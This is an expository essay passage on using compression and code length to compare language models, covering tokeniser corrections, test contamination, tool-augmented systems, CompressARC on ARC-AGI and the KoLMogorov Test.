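Training data probably explain much of this. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same training data and the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities, even when their size, architecture or tokeniser differs. Models from different companies don't share the same training data. The paper also cites a study in which only 39% of benchmark tasks improved predictably with scale.

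### What new text does instead of a charge

Suppose a developer gives a model a perfect memory of a 10 GB archive of old news. If the test consists of articles from the archive, the model needs almost no bits to encode them, and only counting the extra 10 GB would reveal that it had memorized them. If the test uses next month's news, the archive helps only where reporters repeat old passages. This saves almost no bits, so there is no need to count the archive's size.

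In *Ranking LLMs by compression*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) ranked five models on an extract from Wikipedia that some of them had probably seen in training. They also compared only two or three models on each benchmark, so the positive correlation they report between compression and benchmark scores is weak evidence.

A model that has stored general knowledge, such as the names of ministers or the functions of a programming library, will predict new articles and programs better, and its score does not count the space that knowledge takes up. Leaving out the space is appropriate in a test of what the model can do, since stored knowledge is part of its ability. But the same score is a misleading measure of how well the model learns.

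### Old text in new documents

Recent documents can still contain old passages. Tan and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and Xuyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates of older code from their test set.

Even a small overlap between the training text and the test text can matter. If the RWKV model with 13.3 billion weights had memorized an average of 5% of the test text, its score would drop from 6.31% to about 5.99%, level with Gemma-4-31B, a model more than twice its size.

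*Llamazip* (2025) suggests that how well a model compresses a document might reveal whether the document was in its training data. But strong compression can also come from skill, so the score alone can't distinguish skill from prior exposure. A model that finishes training in September may already have seen text from July, so the test text has to change regularly. Scores from different months are then not strictly comparable.

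### Tokenisers

Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the average log loss in nats per token, so it looks better when the tokeniser makes more tokens. Taylor and McCoy found that the tokeniser of the Mixtral models produced 13.8% more tokens than Llama 3's on the same text. To correct for this, they spread each model's total loss over the number of tokens Llama 3 would use:

corrected perplexity = perplexity^(model's tokens ÷ Llama 3's tokens)

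Counting the model's size raises Mixtral 8x7B's perplexity from 4.10 to 4.99, an increase of 21.6%. This can change how models rank. Gemma 3 27B's perplexity rises only from 4.74 to 4.90, which puts it slightly ahead of Mixtral.

Bits per byte and bits per character don't need this correction, though they still depend partly on the tokeniser and the choice of languages. In *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms*, Haddadi and Teahan (2026) tested Llama-3.2-1B on eight languages. Relative to the best conventional compressor, the model did on average more than three times worse on non-English text than on English.

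### When log loss and usefulness diverge

The models most people use have been trained further as assistants. Huang and colleagues excluded such models because they no longer predict arbitrary text, only answers to requests. Assistant training can raise a model's log loss on web text, because the model learns to write differently, even as it becomes more useful. A ranking by compression therefore covers base models and is of little use for judging the effects of later training.

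Shrinking a model can also make its perplexity and accuracy diverge. Xu compared the two in shrunken language models and found correlations from 0.77 on one benchmark to 0.20 on another. This happens because a multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model ranks first, while log loss, which determines perplexity, depends on the probability itself.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.40 and the most likely wrong answer 0.30. If shrinking the model reduces these to 0.04 and 0.03, the right answer takes 3.3 more bits to encode but still ranks first. If shrinking it instead changes them to 0.35 and 0.36, the right answer takes only 0.2 more bits, but the model now gets the question wrong.

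*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) found a similar problem in models for financial tasks. Perplexity on Wikipedia text correctly ranked the shrunken models by how much they lost in classification, but not by how much they lost on questions about numbers. One pruning method preserved much of the classification ability while the numerical ability largely collapsed, a difference that a single average can't show.

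Log loss also counts all bits equally. *The Perplexity Paradox* (2026) points out that perplexity reflects how predictable the language is, not how important it is for a task. An unfamiliar ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits to encode, however well the model understands the text. The word "not" in a medical instruction might take only two or three bits, though missing it could be dangerous. The phone number adds about the same length for every model, so it doesn't affect the ranking. But a model that learns the layout of reference lists may save more bits than one that learns to spot errors in proofs.

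### Measuring whole systems in bits

A language model can often use search engines, calculators and other programs. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) applies the same approach to the model and its tools together. The sender and receiver share the whole system, the task and any context, so only the message needed for each item counts.

If the receiver must recover an exact text, the sender uses arithmetic coding. If many results would be acceptable, the sender can run the system with random seeds from a numbered list and send the number of one that produces an acceptable result. If none does within the limit, the sender uses arithmetic coding instead. The sender also includes one extra bit to indicate which method the receiver should use.

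The value of a tool is the number of bits it saves. These are the main results:

| Task | Added component | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text with each line reversed | A tool that reverses lines | 2.88 bits per byte | 0.74 |
| Chess games | A list of legal moves | 9.83 bits per move | 6.55 |
| Hidden parts of proteins | A related protein as a template | 200.7 bits per protein | 116.8 |
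| Proteins that pass a set of checks | Feedback from the checker | 403.0 bits per protein | 27.6 |
| Answers to quiz questions | Relevant documents | 24.5 bits per answer | 6.2 |

In another experiment, the sender had to convey a short story without preserving its exact wording. Trying 64 possible summaries instead of one reduced the average message from 292 to 128 bits, so the length also depends on how much computation the sender can use.

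Code length is most informative when a system almost never succeeds. If a tool raises the probability of the right answer from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰, the success rate stays close to zero, but the code gets 90 bits shorter. When success is common, code length may add little to the success rate. The checker's feedback reduced failures from 32 to 2 out of 100 proteins. A success takes about six bits and a failure well over a thousand, so nearly all of the saving comes from the 30 fewer failures, which the success rate already shows.

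The effect of leaving out the tools' size varies widely between rows. The reversal tool saves about 280 KB on the one-megabyte test file and needs only a few lines of code, so counting its code would barely reduce the saving. The relevant documents save 18 bits per answer, but sending them would take far more than that. A tool that looked up the answers in a table would get an almost perfect score if its size were left out. As with single models, the system has to be final before anyone creates the test items. Qin and Zhang present their small experiments, most with about 100 items each, as demonstrations of the method.

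### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The main argument for counting size is that a high score may reflect a large store of knowledge rather than intelligence. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argues more generally in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers who know a task in advance can reach any level of skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A fair comparison has to control for what the systems knew at the start, how much experience they had, and how far the new tasks differ from earlier ones.

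By this definition, how well a model compresses new text measures its skill. Two models could get the same score even if one trained on ten times as much text as the other.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning is all people ordinarily mean by intelligence, but accepts it as one sign of intelligence. A doctor who studied longer than a colleague isn't a worse doctor as a result, and a patient would care mainly about skill.

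Counting the weights wouldn't measure Chollet's quantity either. The two models with the same score in the example could have weights of exactly the same size. They differ in their training data, which the size of the weights doesn't show.

### Solving a puzzle by compressing it

Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply that rule to a final grid. Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only basic ideas such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

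Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, built CompressARC, a network that starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. It searches for a short program that prints all the known grids, and lets the same program fill in the missing one. The program works as follows:

1. It uses a stored seed to draw a set of random numbers, called z.
2. A network with 76,000 weights turns z into probabilities for the colour of every cell, including those in the missing grid.
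3. A second stored seed picks colours from these probabilities so that the known grids come out exactly right.
4. The cells of the missing grid can take any colours the network finds likely, so they add nothing to the program's length.

Finding the actual seeds would take too long, so CompressARC minimises their expected lengths:

loss = KL(learned distribution of z ‖ standard bell curve) − log p(known grids)

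The first term is the length of the seed for z, by the same reasoning as in relative entropy coding. The second is the length of the seed that corrects the colours. In practice, Liao and Gu give the second term extra weight because this works better.

CompressARC's loss has no term for the weights, although the program would have to store a new set for every puzzle. At 16 bits each, the weights would take about 1.2 million bits, while a puzzle with eight grids of 100 cells and ten colours takes only about 2,700 bits without any model. A strict count would therefore make CompressARC's descriptions far longer than the puzzles, so the method is only inspired by minimum description length.

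The network's design limits what it can memorise without that information being counted. It treats all colours alike, and does the same for rotated and mirrored versions of a grid, so anything that distinguishes red from blue or up from down has to come from z, which is counted. In one puzzle, the colour of each box depends on its direction from the centre. After training, only 4 of the 18 parts of z still contained information. They encoded the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to directions.

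With about 20 minutes of training per puzzle and two guesses, CompressARC solved 34.75% of the public training puzzles and 20% of the public evaluation puzzles. Liao and Gu compare it with other methods, which in some cases used different sets of puzzles:

| Method | What it trained on | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force search through rules | Nothing | 40% |
| Ordinary image network (U-Net) | The puzzle itself | 0.75% |
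| CompressARC | The puzzle itself | 20% |
| HRM, a small recursive network | ARC-AGI puzzles | 40.3% |
| OpenAI's o3 | Internet-scale data | 87.5% |

According to ARC Prize, which runs the contests, CompressARC scored about 4% on ARC-AGI-2, the next version of the benchmark. The winning entry in the 2025 contest relied on artificially generated training puzzles and scored 24%. The o3 result dates from December 2024, so pretrained models were already far ahead of CompressARC two years ago.

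CompressARC shows that a network can solve some of these puzzles with hardly any experience, but it had considerable built-in knowledge. Liao and Gu designed its layers by hand for this kind of puzzle and used the public training puzzles to improve the design. The brute-force search scored twice as high without learning anything, which illustrates Chollet's point that built-in knowledge can produce skill.

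### Writing the shortest program

In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ask language models to write a short program that prints a given sequence of bytes. The receiver needs only the program and a Python interpreter, not the language model, so the model's weights don't belong in the code length, however large they are. Anything useful the model has memorised must still be written into the program, which adds to the code length.

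The sequences came from recorded speech, Wikipedia, human DNA and a generator that combines simple patterns. In the main test, the generated sequences averaged 76 bytes and the others were 128 bytes long. The table gives the percentage of programs that printed the right sequence. The figure in brackets is the average size of the correct programs divided by the gzipped size of the same data, so a figure below 1 is better than gzip.

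| Model | Speech, 8-bit | DNA | Wikipedia | Generated patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 15.0% (1.66) | 24.8% (2.06) | 6.5% (3.17) | 33.3% (2.18) |
| GPT-4o | 36.4% (1.43) | 50.3% (1.73) | 54.2% (1.94) | 44.7% (1.65) |
| SeqCoder-8B | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 92.5% (0.56) |

A program that lists the bytes would always be correct, so many of the failures were copying errors. Even the correct programs from the two general models were longer than gzip's output. In a sample of correct programs for real data, over 95% repeated the input in some form. There may have been little else to find, since a passage of 128 bytes has few patterns that save more space than the code needed to express them.

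Yoran and colleagues trained SeqCoder on a million generated sequences and the programs that produced them. It did very well on new sequences of that kind but failed on real data. It also wrote its programs in a small language made for the patterns in the generated sequences, so they were shorter than they would have been in Python, but the score doesn't count the knowledge built into that language.

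All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how well current models would do. At the time, the researchers found OpenAI's o1-mini about as good as GPT-4o.

### Three quantities

Huang and colleagues measure skill, while Chollet wants to measure the efficiency of learning. The size of the weights concerns a third quantity, the space it takes to store a skill. Each calls for a different count:

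| Quantity | Suitable code length | What it charges for |
|---|---|---|
| Skill the model has | New data, for a receiver who already has the model | Prediction errors only |
| Efficiency of learning | Prequential code, plus the program that starts the learning | Prediction errors throughout training |
| Economy of storage | Two-part code with compactly stored weights | The weights and the remaining prediction errors |

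In the earlier example from the Chinchilla scaling law, models with 7.7 and 70 billion weights reach the same loss, so they are equally skilled on that kind of text. The larger one learns more efficiently because it needs about a ninth as much training text. The smaller one is more economical if the weights are stored directly, but the larger one might be more economical under a requential code.

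The prequential code only partly matches Chollet's definition. It measures built-in knowledge by the length of the starting program, but CompressARC shows that a fairly short program can contain a great deal of useful design. The code also has to include any pretraining data, because if the receiver already has a pretrained model, a short code for a new task may reflect earlier experience instead of fast learning.

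Tests on new text can provide some evidence about learning if they track how compression improves within a document. Tan and colleagues did this with scientific papers. Between the first and second kilobyte, an RWKV model with 7.2 billion weights did better than Qwen3-8B by 0.07 percentage points, but between the 16th and 32nd kilobyte it did worse by 0.37 points. The later result depends less on what the models learned in training and more on how well they use the preceding text.
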